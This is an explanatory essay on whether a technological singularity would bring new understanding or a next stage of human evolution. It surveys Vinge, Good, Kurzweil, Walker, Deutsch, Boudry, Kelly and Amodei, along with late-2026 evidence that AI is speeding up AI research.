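# Would a technological singularity bring new understanding or a next stage of human evolution?

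## What the two claims mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, driven by machines that improve themselves, changes faster than people can follow or predict. Mathematicians developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, science fiction writers took it up, and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a wide public through his books. Its advocates claim that minds will come to understand the world at a level humans have never reached, and that evolution will continue past the human form. Each claim has several versions that depend on different things happening, and people who argue about them often have different versions in mind. Writers add to the confusion by using the word "singularity" in three senses.

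### Accelerating change, explosion, limit of prediction

The oldest sense of "singularity" is accelerating change. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the term in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). It quotes a 1958 tribute in which Stanislaw Ulam recalled talking with John von Neumann about technical progress that kept speeding up and seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. Kurzweil popularized this sense in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued that information technology improves exponentially because engineers use each generation of tools to build the next, and he put the singularity at 2045. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps that date. He expects people to merge with their machines, which he counts as the fifth of six epochs in the history of the universe. Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point where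 a quantity stops having a finite value, as 1/x does at x = 0. An exponential curve gets very steep but has a finite value on every date, so Kurzweil's use of the word is a metaphor for how the speed would feel to people living through it.

An intelligence explosion is a more specific idea. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is work of that kind, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought the machine more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also held that the explosion would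 require some new understanding first, because engineers would have to learn more about the human brain or human thought to build the machine, and he put forward a theory of how groups of brain cells hold memory and meaning. Later writers mostly say "superintelligence", meaning a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

Whether fast progress becomes an explosion depends on how quickly doubling times shrink. Suppose machine ability takes one year to double, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, never exceeds two years, so the model fits an unlimited number of doublings into a finite time. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, although physical limits would end any real process sooner. If the first doubling takes T years and each later one takes a fraction q of the time before it, the total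 is T/(1 − q) whenever q is below 1. If q is exactly 1, ability grows exponentially but stays finite at any given time, and if q is above 1, growth slows down. A single jump in the pace of research does not show which case holds, because a laboratory that works twice as fast could make two years of progress every year indefinitely without an explosion. The dispute is over whether each gain brings the next one sooner. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that if the current acceleration does compound, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

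Good's loop is now called recursive self-improvement. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term and asks what the "self" refers to. The question matters because, as long as people choose the goals, buy the chips and judge the results, the thing that improves itself is a company that uses machines, and companies have done that for a long time.

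Vinge himself used "singularity" to mean a limit on prediction, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". As a novelist, he had noticed that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully kept running into what he called an opaque wall across the future, because they could not write convincingly about characters much cleverer than themselves. He thought the singularity could come about in four ways: through artificial intelligence, large computer networks that "wake up", links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, or direct biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He considered greater-than-human intelligence essential to the singularity, and without it he foresaw only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

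### Who would understand more

Understanding something means grasping why it is so, well enough to explain it and apply it to new cases. Someone can know a fact or make a correct prediction without understanding why. A home baker may know that dough rises faster near the radiator, and after a winter of recording temperatures and rising times, she can predict to within a few minutes when it will be ready. If she then learns that yeast is alive, feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off gas that the dough traps, she can work out cases that aren't in her notebook. A night in the refrigerator will slow the rise without ruining the bread, and too much salt will also slow it. Dough heated throughout to 60 °C will hardly rise because the heat kills the yeast, although extending the trend in her notebook would give the fastest rise.

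A clever machine could give people a fact, a forecast or an explanation, but only an explanation they grasp adds to their understanding. So the promise of new understanding depends on who is supposed to receive it. In the most generous version, machines find out why things are so and teach it to any living humans willing to learn, with the brains they have now. In a second version, the understanding goes to humans with minds enlarged by implants, drugs or altered genes. In a third, only machines understand, and people benefit as a patient does from a drug whose chemistry she cannot follow.

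Vinge called enhancement "intelligence amplification" and thought it was probably an easier way to reach superhuman minds than pure AI, since humans already have working minds to build on. His proposals ranged from chess teams of one person and one computer to electrodes in the brain. He was less sure that the person would survive the process in a meaningful sense. He reasoned that a mind that lives indefinitely must keep growing, and asked, when it looks back, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?" If it would have very little, enhancement is closer to replacing humans with minds that have new understanding than to giving humans that understanding.

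His definition also complicates the promise as a whole, since an event that humans cannot comprehend would not obviously help them understand more. From one angle, he wrote, the world after the singularity is a place "where we can truly know one another and understand the deepest mysteries". Yet he closes his essay with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes when it has "passed beyond the scale of our comprehension". The "we" who understand the mysteries are minds that can copy, merge and resize themselves. He considers it a wonderful dream for ordinary people to have obedient superhuman servants, but even then he expected them to live in a universe they "never really understood, but filled with benevolent gods".

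Part of this conflict comes from assuming that an event nobody can predict also can't be understood afterwards. Nobody in 1850 could have predicted quantum mechanics in full detail, because that would have meant already having the theory, but students now learn it in a few years. If the singularity is only a limit on prediction, living humans might understand it once someone explains what happened.

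Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind, and whether people could understand a superintelligence depends on which kind it is. A "weakly" superhuman mind is a human-like mind that runs faster, so people could in principle retrace its reasoning, given enough time and patience. A "strongly" superhuman mind differs in kind. To show the gap, Vinge imagined speeding up a dog's mind and doubted that even a thousand years of canine thought would produce one human insight. If superintelligence differs from people as people differ from dogs, explanation may not help people understand it.

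Even then, some understanding might remain. A participant in an early online debate about the essay, collected in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, pointed out that creatures can survive alongside humans with models that capture only the parts of human behaviour they care about. People might likewise draw simple conclusions about how posthumans will act without following their thoughts. Posthumans here are descendants or creations of humanity with abilities far outside the human range.

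### What a "next stage" of evolution could be

Natural selection changes a population when its members vary, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of offspring. A course of antibiotics shows this within days. A few of the bacteria in an infected wound happen to carry a gene that protects them from the drug. The drug kills most of the others, while the protected bacteria keep dividing and pass on the gene. Soon most of the population is resistant, although no bacterium tried to become resistant and few changed during their lives. Selection favours whatever reproduces well in present conditions and has no goal, so biologists do not arrange species on a ladder. "Next stage" is therefore a figure of speech that must be restated literally before anyone can test it.

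Vinge mostly used evolution to compare how fast problems get solved. He wrote that animals often solve new problems no faster than natural selection, which tests solutions in the real world. Humans can be thousands of times faster because they test solutions in their heads, and machines would be faster still. The comparison leaves open who would descend from whom, what they would inherit, and whether any of them would be human.

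Read most literally, "a next stage of human evolution" means a change in the inherited traits of the human population. This could happen because new conditions favour some people's children over others' or because parents alter the genes they pass on. Even a brain implant that greatly changed its owner would not count by itself, because her children would not inherit it.

On a bolder reading, humans and machines would form a new evolutionary individual, a unit that varies, reproduces and inherits as a whole, so that selection acts on the unit. Something similar happened when two microbes became the complex cell. Vinge drew on the biologist Lynn Margulis, who argued that cooperation between species is a great driving force in evolution. He suggested that designers of office networks should regard a group of people at work as "a combination organism".

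The next stage could also mean a successor, which is a machine or posthuman that takes humanity's place, whether or not it descends from humans biologically. Vinge counted the physical extinction of humanity among the possible outcomes. The best he could ask for was "that humans themselves would become their own successors", a kind of succession that is similar to enhancement.

The six readings can come true separately or in combination. For example, machines might teach living people a great deal while human biology stays much the same, or they might replace people without teaching them anything.

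| Reading | What would have to happen | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living humans understand more | Machines find explanations that unaided people can learn | People who have studied machine results solve new problems without the machine | Experts can check and use the results but cannot say why they hold |
| Enhanced humans understand more | Implants, drugs or altered genes widen what a person can conceive | Enhanced people use ideas that other experts cannot learn in any amount of time | Enhancement brings speed or memory and no new ideas |
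| Only machines understand | Machines form explanations that no human can follow | Machines reason correctly about unfamiliar cases, and people who study the reasoning stay lost | Machines fail on unfamiliar cases, or people learn the explanations after all |
| Humans change biologically | Inherited traits shift across the population | Gene frequencies change over generations because of the technology | The changes end with the people who have them |
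| Humans and machines form a new individual | The pair reproduces and inherits as one unit | Neither part can reproduce alone, and selection acts on the whole | People and machines go on reproducing separately |
| Machines succeed humans | Machines maintain and copy themselves and take over humanity's place | Lines of machines persist and spread with no human upkeep | Machines go on depending on human labour and human institutions |

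### The self-improvement loop in late 2026

Biological change does not require a machine cleverer than a person, but the more ambitious versions of the other readings do, and their advocates usually expect Good's loop to produce it. At the end of November 2026 nobody has shown a self-sustaining loop, although AI is clearly speeding up AI research. The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems and that spent about eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index of standard tests had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, while human researchers remained in charge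 and used the models largely as assistants. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times and two of its caveats, that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that earlier growth may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold, AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. According to the company filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), it based this on the models it expects and on its overall rate of progress. Doubling the pace is still some way from a self-sustaining loop. Before METR's results appeared, the futurist Ramez Naam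 was sceptical of recursive self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that AI systems cannot yet build their successors but might be able to before long, a line that Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes with some scorn.

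## Whether smarter minds could grasp what humans cannot

If only machines or enhanced people are to gain new understanding, there must be something for them to understand that present-day humans cannot. The usual reason for expecting this is a comparison with animals, like the one Vinge made with dogs. The Greek philosopher Heraclitus wrote that the wisest man would look like an ape beside a god, and the American philosopher William James compared people to cats and dogs that live in our libraries with no inkling of what goes on there. Written out, the argument has five steps:

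1. Humans understand things, such as quantum physics, that no chimpanzee could learn from any teacher.
2. They can do so because of differences in the brain, which natural selection produced.
3. The human brain is not the best brain possible.
4. People or their machines can therefore produce a mind that exceeds ours as much as ours exceeds a chimpanzee's.
5. That mind would understand things that no human could learn from any teacher.

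Few writers on the subject deny that humans out-think chimpanzees because they have better brains, or that a brain better than the human one is possible. Writers disagree about whether anyone can make a similar advance beyond humans, and whether the resulting minds could learn things that humans never could, just as humans can learn things that chimpanzees cannot.

### Walker's larger primate

The philosopher Mark Walker, in *Prolegomena to Any Future Philosophy* (2002), tried to turn the comparison into a scientific hypothesis. He began with the old complaint that philosophy aims at a complete account of reality but philosophers seem unable to provide one. Some philosophers deny this gap between aim and ability, some want to lower the aim, and others, such as Thomas Nagel, would keep trying while expecting to fall short. Walker suggested making better philosophers, a proposal he called inflationism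 and summed up in the slogan "philosophy ought to abandon us".

Humans have larger brains than orangutans, orangutans have larger brains than Great Danes, and their intelligence follows the same order. From this, Walker hypothesized that a primate with a brain of 2,200 cubic centimetres (cc) would exceed humans in intelligence by as much as humans exceed chimpanzees. He also hypothesized that it could discover and think about aspects of the universe as far beyond humans as those humans can grasp are beyond chimpanzees. He put the brain of a modern human at about 1,300 cc and that of an australopithecine, an early relative of humans, at about 600 cc. A great ape of human body size would have about 400 cc.

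Walker admitted that nobody has a scale for measuring intelligence across species. Biologists can rank an orangutan above a dog and below a human, but they can't say that a human is 15 times as intelligent as an orangutan. "The same margin" therefore has no definite meaning yet, and Walker's own figures give different results depending on whether it means a difference or a ratio. The new primate's 2,200 cc brain is 900 cc larger than a human's 1,300 cc brain, which is itself 900 cc larger than an ape's 400 cc brain. But the human brain is 3.25 times the size of the ape brain, while the new primate's is only about 1.7 times the size of the human brain. Matching the ratio would take a brain of about 4,200 cc, close to the 4,000 cc that Walker imagined for a later generation, designed by the first. Elsewhere in the paper he guesses that the gap would resemble the one between humans and australopithecines,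 which is smaller than the gap in his hypothesis.

### What brain size predicts

Brain size and intelligence are only weakly linked, even across species. Whales have bigger brains than people but are not more intelligent. Large bodies need more brain to run them, so biologists compare brain volume with body weight. Walker knew this, and he also mentioned that the brain's outer layer, or the division of labour between its two halves, might matter more than total volume. He left open whether 2,200 cc would be necessary or sufficient. As a first test, he suggested engineering rats with brains twice the normal size to see whether they became more intelligent.

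Comparisons among humans give his hypothesis little support. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues pooled 88 studies that compared people's brain volume with their intelligence test scores. They found a correlation of 0.24, which means volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. One standard deviation of human brain volume is roughly 130 cc, so a 2,200 cc brain is about seven standard deviations above average. If the trend stayed linear, a brain that size would raise the score by 0.24 × 7, or about 1.7 standard deviations. That is about 25 IQ points, and many people already score that far above average.

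A line extended so far beyond the data deserves little weight. People also differ much less from one another than species do. The blog Slate Star Codex relays Yudkowsky's view that the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial compared with the immense gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee, whether one counts neurons, brain structure or the evolutionary work involved. A weak correlation within the narrow human range could therefore hide a strong effect beyond it.

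Neuron counts don't settle the matter either. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted about 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human figure of 86 billion. Most of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. The cerebral cortex, which is central to reasoning and planning, has under 6 billion neurons in the elephant and about 16 billion in a human, which fits the two species' abilities. But Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated that the equivalent part of a pilot whale's brain has about 37 billion. Nobody thinks pilot whales are twice as capable of abstract thought as humans, so the way neurons connect must matter a great deal.

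The brains of human ancestors grew as their intelligence rose, but Yudkowsky warns in *New report*, the 2013 announcement of his paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion, that this growth does not show how much intelligence each extra cubic centimetre added. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so brains grow over generations only if the extra tissue helps enough offspring survive to make up for the energy it uses. The growth therefore shows that extra tissue came to help survival and reproduction more than before, presumably because the wiring had improved.

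The figure of 2,200 cc therefore has little support, but the broader claim that someone could produce a more intelligent mind does not depend on it. Walker also considered selective breeding and computers. He cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from a small piece of the retina and expected robots to match human intelligence around 2040. Even if one of these methods produced a more intelligent mind, it would remain unclear whether that mind would have thoughts that humans cannot have, or would have human thoughts faster and in greater numbers.

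### Whether difficulty depends on the mind

Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion by considering what makes a problem hard. In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) described his 1996 essay *Staring Into The Singularity* as an attempt to drive home the "utter incomprehensibility" of beings smarter than humans. The essay's best-known idea is that no problem is hard in itself, because what baffles one mind may be obvious to another.

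Six years later, in *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky (2002) gave a reason for expecting this. He argued that a more intelligent mind is better at generalizing. Someone who has solved a Rubik's Cube might find a four-dimensional version a new puzzle, while a better generalizer would see the same problem again and lose interest. Problems that could occupy an ape for years bore people, but people have found a larger supply of their own. He concluded that each rise in intelligence opens up more problems than it closes, though he acknowledged that he didn't have the mathematics to prove it.

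Any mind that works by computation, however intelligent, will find some problems hard. Suppose a computer could use the length of any provable statement in arithmetic to calculate a maximum length for its shortest proof. It could then find out whether any statement was provable by trying every possible proof up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no computer can do this for every statement, so no computer can calculate such a maximum. Some short statements must therefore have proofs longer than any limit one could compute in advance. Stronger axioms shorten some of these proofs, but other statements will still have proofs that exceed any such limit.

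Ordinary practical problems can also remain hard for a smarter mind. One example is finding a salesman's shortest route through a list of cities. With the best methods known that guarantee an exact answer, each added city roughly doubles the work, so a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more cities. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern relays an argument that raising intelligence might itself be a problem of this kind, with the same amount of computation producing a smaller gain at each higher level. Nobody has shown that it is, but the salesman's problem shows that a far more powerful mind could get only slightly further than ours, even on a question that people understand perfectly well.

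### Cognitive closure

The British philosopher Colin McGinn argued that humans fail at some problems because the make-up of their minds prevents them from ever forming the concepts needed, not just because they lack mental power. A mind with this limitation is cognitively closed to the problem, as dogs are to prime numbers. McGinn believes that people are closed to the mind–body problem, the question of how events in the brain give rise to conscious experience. He thinks it has a natural solution that humans will never find. According to Torres's *The Future of Philosophy is CYBORG* (2020), McGinn speculates that philosophers will be just as perplexed in a million years, and advises them to get on with smaller tasks such as analysing concepts and systematizing the sciences.

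Noam Chomsky and Jerry Fodor reached similar views by considering humans as one species among others. Chomsky distinguished problems, which people can solve at least in principle, from mysteries, which they cannot. Fodor argued that if a creature's inborn make-up limits which concepts it can acquire, there will be thoughts it cannot think, and he noted that everyone accepts this about spiders.

In *Transhumanism and Philosophy*, Torres (2014) describes two ways a question can be closed to a mind. The mind may be able to ask the question but not answer it, which Torres thinks is the human position on consciousness, causation and knowledge. Or it may be unable even to ask, just as a dog doesn't know what a palindrome is or that it is missing anything. What counts as a mystery then depends on the species, so a superintelligence could have more concepts than people do and see answers that they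 can't.

Torres's evidence is that philosophy has made little or no progress on its oldest questions, while science has advanced enormously. Cognitive closure, a limit on what human minds can grasp, would explain this, but so would other things. Some of the old questions may be badly put and have no answer for anyone. Philosophy has also tended to lose subjects, such as physics and psychology, once people learned how to answer their questions, which leaves it with the unsolved ones. Its record would also look much the same if humans could answer its questions but were slow to do so.

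### More capacity or new concepts

Torres also takes up the distinction between weakly and strongly superhuman minds. In his account, the weak kind is faster than a human mind and has better memory and organization, while the strong kind can form concepts that humans cannot. A weak superintelligence could not have new kinds of thoughts, but it could still be extremely useful. Human knowledge has grown quickly while each person's memory and lifespan have stayed roughly the same, so each person now knows a smaller share of it than ever. A mind that had read everything might notice that a method from soil chemistry solves a problem in cancer research, and any specialist could then follow the reasoning.

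Examples meant to show that smarter minds could have concepts beyond human grasp often show only that such minds could hold more information. To show how the truth might lie beyond human thought, Walker imagined that the correct theory of the universe lists 10⁵⁴ initial conditions, each of which takes at least 10⁵⁴ bits to write down. Nobody could hold that theory in mind because it is too long, but anyone who knows what an initial condition and a bit are can understand what kind of theory it is.

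Torres compares philosophers to a man called Ted, who trains for years to move a one-ton boulder and fails because human muscles have limits. If Ted had spent that time building a crane he could step into and operate, he would have moved the boulder at the push of a button. But the crane would only have given him more force, because he already understood what moving the boulder meant. The same problem applies to a forecast Torres cites from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in which repeated embryo selection raises IQ by nearly 130 points. IQ scores rank people against each other on questions that people wrote, so a rise of 130 points would mean extraordinary performance on such questions but would not show whether the person had acquired a concept that nobody else could learn.

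Walker himself points out a problem for any defender of new concepts. People can say what a chimpanzee fails to understand because they understand it, but saying what people fail to understand would require the understanding they supposedly lack. The three main replies to the ape analogy all use this problem in some way.

### Davidson on minds nobody could interpret

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued against the idea of a conceptual scheme, the set of concepts with which a mind makes sense of its experience. He held that two creatures have different schemes only if nobody can translate one's language into the other's, and he asked what could justify calling something a language if nobody could translate it.

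A traveller who hears a stranger say the same word whenever rain begins might guess that it means "rain". Her guess assumes that the stranger can tell when it is raining and is not lying. She has to make such assumptions all the time, because if the stranger might be wrong about everything, any word could mean anything. Davidson called this the principle of charity. If every guess fails, however long she tries, she no longer has a reason to think that the noises are speech. On Davidson's view, then, nobody could ever have good grounds for saying that a creature has thoughts that are wholly beyond interpretation. He added that where translation fails only in places, no one can cleanly separate a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs.

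Davidson expressly set aside the possibility that translation might work in only one direction, but Walker pursued it. An adult can translate everything a five-year-old says, while the child cannot put everything the adult says into her own words. A superintelligence might stand in the same relation to people as the adult does to the child. The example supports Walker less than it seems to, because the child grows up and learns the missing words from the people she could not follow, as English speakers learned to talk about radioactive decay. Heraclitus compared humans to both apes and children. The comparison to children suggests that people could learn to understand a superintelligence, while the comparison to apes suggests that they could not.

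Walker's other reply avoids this. Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and other vervets respond by running into trees, looking up or searching the grass. The calls carry information but aren't a language by Davidson's definition. Walker argued that if some communication falls short of language, some might go beyond it, which he called "hyperlanguage". Davidson's proof that people could translate every language would then be irrelevant. But Walker defines a hyperlanguage as something that no one can translate into a language, and this definition doesn't establish whether any exist.

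Davidson's argument is strong against the idea of a completely alien mind, but much weaker against the idea of a mind that people can mostly, but not fully, interpret. For example, a machine might talk normally about weather, money and chemistry, but also produce long passages that nobody could follow. If it then cured a disease using a method described in those passages, people would have good evidence that the passages meant something.

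### Deutsch on universal explainers

The British physicist David Deutsch, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), offers a reason to think that the step from ape to human can happen only once. He compares minds to computers. A pocket calculator can do a few fixed operations, while a general-purpose computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Later designs can be faster or hold more data, but they can't run any program that a general-purpose computer couldn't already run in principle. Deutsch believes that minds have a similar threshold, and that humans, unlike other animals, have crossed it. This makes humans what he calls universal explainers, able to create and understand any explanation that any mind can understand. In his view, a superintelligence would have advantages only in speed and memory, and people could use technology to increase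 their own.

If he is right, the argument fails at the step from "humans exceed apes" to "something could exceed humans in the same way", because a mind cannot be more than universal. His view would also make sense of why the change in humans was so abrupt, perhaps because language carried our ancestors over the threshold. He also argues that claiming part of nature is permanently beyond human explanation is no better justified than appealing to the supernatural.

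The comparison with computers supports part of this. If a superintelligence runs on a computer, a person with a pencil and unlimited paper and time could carry out every one of its steps. Working 16 hours a day at one step a second, the person would finish about 1.7 billion steps in 80 years. An ordinary processor does that many in about a second, but the difference in speed does not affect what is possible in principle.

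A person could carry out every step of a superintelligence's thinking without understanding it. Yudkowsky imagines a person named Carol who works by hand through the operations of a superintelligence that is enjoying itself. Carol is bored, and she sees only the small, repetitive steps, not the larger structure they make up. Deutsch doesn't claim that copying steps is understanding. He thinks people come to understand things by guessing at explanations and criticizing their guesses, and that this process has no limit. The theorems about computers show that a universal machine can run any program, but it remains a conjecture that the particular program running in human heads can arrive at any idea. Fodor's point about inborn limits on concepts directly contradicts that conjecture, and neither he nor Deutsch has an experiment that would decide between them.

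Even if Deutsch is right, a mind that needs a million years to reach an explanation will never reach it in practice. His reply rules out a permanent barrier to human understanding, but machines could still come to understand far more than people do. Technology could narrow that gap only by changing people a good deal.

### Boudry on tools and groups

The Belgian philosopher Maarten Boudry disputes the argument for closure. In The Next Web's *Why philosophers believe we've reached peak human intelligence* (2019), he asks readers to imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. They would have found an ape with narrow senses, no writing or mathematics, and a brain adapted to medium-sized solid objects. They might well have reported that most of the universe was beyond its understanding. People today have much the same biology, yet they know about viruses, black holes and curved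 space-time.

The aliens would have gone wrong by studying the unaided brain. Telescopes and Geiger counters turn signals people cannot sense into ones they can. Paper extends memory, and mathematics lets people work with ideas they could not picture. Above all, people learn from one another, so a population can build knowledge that no member could have reached alone. Boudry concludes that anyone who says a problem will defeat humanity forever must show why no combination of tools and people could help, and that McGinn has not done so. He also doubts that inquiry would stop abruptly even if it had limits. Progress might slow gradually, with each step taking more effort than the last.

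Boudry also borrows an objection from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A dog can't find out whether there is a largest prime number, but it can't understand the question either. Humans do understand the questions that McGinn says they can't answer, and can refine them, so the comparison with dogs fails. Boudry wonders whether a question could be perfectly clear to humans even though they could never find the answer. This is possible at least in arithmetic, where the shortest proof of a short, easily understood statement can be too long to fit in the observable universe. But that is a limit of capacity, so it doesn't support McGinn's idea of a missing concept.

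Dennett's objection does not cover questions that nobody can ask. Boudry accepts that there may be some, but says that because no one can know anything about them, it is arrogant to announce that they will always remain unknown. This is a fair point against McGinn's confidence. It is also a reason to be cautious about the claim that tools and groups will always be enough, because the successes Boudry lists are necessarily all things that people turned out to be able to understand.

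Boudry's examples cover two achievements, understanding something and calculating it correctly. A microscope helps a person understand infection by showing her bacteria. A climate model combines the effects of more processes than anybody can picture, and its users may trust a forecast without being able to explain it. With his colleague Michael Vlerick, Boudry distinguishes failing to find a true theory from finding it and failing to make sense of it. He mentions quantum mechanics as a possible case of the second, since physicists use it with great success and Richard Feynman said that nobody understands it. Tools and groups can clearly help people find correct theories, but they bring understanding only if someone can grasp the result.

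### A long proof and a missing concept

Suppose a machine produces a proof of 10 billion lines. A mathematician who reads a line every ten seconds, for eight hours a day and 300 days a year, would get through about 43 million lines in a fifty-year career. She could not finish the proof alone, but about 230 mathematicians could divide it among them. Each could then write a page about what her share establishes and how. If the proof has a clear structure, a newcomer could read the 230 pages in a week or two and see why the theorem is true. Boudry's and Deutsch's replies both work fully in this case.

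If the proof consists of billions of unrelated cases, each page will do little more than verify its own cases. People can then know that the theorem is true without being able to explain why, a complaint also made about some machine proofs of 2026. A mind with a vast memory could survey all the cases at once and might notice a pattern, which it could teach to people if the pattern was simple. If there was no pattern, the mind would see every case but have no deeper explanation to offer.

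A missing concept would be different, though nobody can give a human example without having the concept, so I'll use a dog instead. However seven biscuits were arranged in front of it, they would never form two or more equal rows of at least two. With a perfect memory, a thousand-year life and a pack of equally gifted companions, the dog would remember more arrangements of more biscuits. It still wouldn't have the idea of a prime number, one divisible only by 1 and itself, so it couldn't wonder whether there is a largest prime.

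People would be in the dog's position only if a machine successfully used some idea in unfamiliar cases and every attempt to teach people that idea failed. A trained reader can explain any page of the long proof and apply its method to a new problem, and more readers always get further. If people lacked a necessary concept, nobody could understand some page, even with more time and helpers. Checking that page by rule would not count as understanding it, because a computer can do that without understanding anything.

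The test can show that people have learned an idea, but it can't conclusively show that they are unable to. For about two thousand years, mathematicians tried to derive Euclid's parallel postulate, which concerns lines that never meet, from his other assumptions. In 1800, someone could reasonably have concluded from their failures that the problem was beyond human understanding. By 1832, Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai had published geometries in which the postulate is false, and undergraduates now learn them.

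## What thinking alone cannot discover

Lobachevsky and Bolyai could work out their geometries by reasoning alone, but finding out which geometry describes real space takes observation. Einstein's theory of gravity, in which matter curves space and time, implied that the Sun bends passing starlight by a particular amount. To check this in 1919, astronomers had to travel to Brazil and the island of Príncipe and photograph stars during a total eclipse. A superintelligence may likewise have every concept it needs and still lack facts, so how much it could discover depends on how much of discovery is thinking rather than gathering facts from the world.

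### Kelly on intelligence and work

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, thought believers in the singularity had this proportion badly wrong. In *Thinkism*, Kelly (2008) quoted a scenario in which a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours. A few hours later it has learned to design proteins, and it emails orders to laboratories that make them. Within two days a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building more advanced devices. Kelly agreed that people could probably build a mind smarter than themselves, perhaps well before 2045, but he expected "not much" to happen the day after.

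Kelly thought the scenario confused intelligence with work. Nobody can learn how cells age just by reading and thinking about every published paper, because the papers do not contain the necessary data. Someone has to run experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Computer simulations don't remove the problem, since someone must check a simulated cell against a real one, which lives at its own pace. Kelly accepted that AI would speed up science and generate questions no human would ask, but he denied that the results would come at once.

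One part of the scenario has since come close to happening. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold program predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods, and did so in hours or less, where a laboratory might need months. But it relied on training data from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over about half a century. Few other fields have a collection of results as large or as tidy.

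### Anissimov's reply

The futurist Michael Anissimov answered Kelly in *Think Twice* (2013). He divided the dispute into two questions: how much data a given mind needs to reach a conclusion, and whether anyone can collect data faster than people do now.

On the first question, Anissimov listed inventions that came long after people had everything they needed to make them. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, yet nobody is known to have flown one before 1783. Craftsmen made lenses about 2,700 years ago, but nobody saw cells through a microscope until the 1660s. He concluded that a cleverer person could have combined what was available much sooner. These examples benefit from hindsight, because people remember the combinations that worked and forget the many that didn't. Even so, they make it likely that people already have the data for some discoveries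 they haven't yet made.

Anissimov's other evidence is weaker. In one study, about half the people recognised Napoleon in a picture of only 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits of information. Anissimov took this as a sign that scientific breakthroughs might also need surprisingly little data. But picking one face out of 10,000 familiar ones takes only about 13 bits, and the viewers could not have identified Napoleon if they had never seen a portrait of him. The study shows that a mind with many earlier observations can do a lot with a small new one. This would help an AI that had read all of science, but the AI would still need those earlier observations.

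On the second question, Anissimov named four ways to speed up experiments: run each faster, learn more from each, run many at once, and choose the most useful ones. One robotic system he cited tests 1,536 chemical compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. He imagined warehouses full of such machines. He also suggested that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand, but he gave no example of this.

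Running experiments at the same time helps only when none of them depends on another's result. A biologist testing whether a drug makes mice live longer will get a much more reliable answer from a thousand mice than from ten, but she will still have to wait two or three years for them to grow old. If the result suggests a better dose, she must start again with young mice. A commenter on *Think Twice* similarly argued that civilisation as a whole will move at the pace of its slowest parts as the others speed up, and gave the example of particle accelerators, which have not improved at anything like the rate of computer chips.

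### Amodei on returns to intelligence

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is the most detailed attempt at a middle position. He imagined millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it implausible that they would transform the world in days, and equally implausible that they would add very little. He proposed asking, for each task, how much extra intelligence adds when everything else stays the same, as economists do for an extra worker or machine. For example, an air force with too few planes gains nothing from hiring more pilots.

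Amodei listed five things that could limit progress even when intelligence is plentiful. Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed, and many experiments must be done one after another. The necessary data may not exist, as in particle physics, where there are too few experiments to choose between competing theories. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. People impose limits through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials, and physics imposes others, such as the speed of light. Amodei expected AI to get around many of these limits over time. It might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals, or design a bigger particle accelerator.

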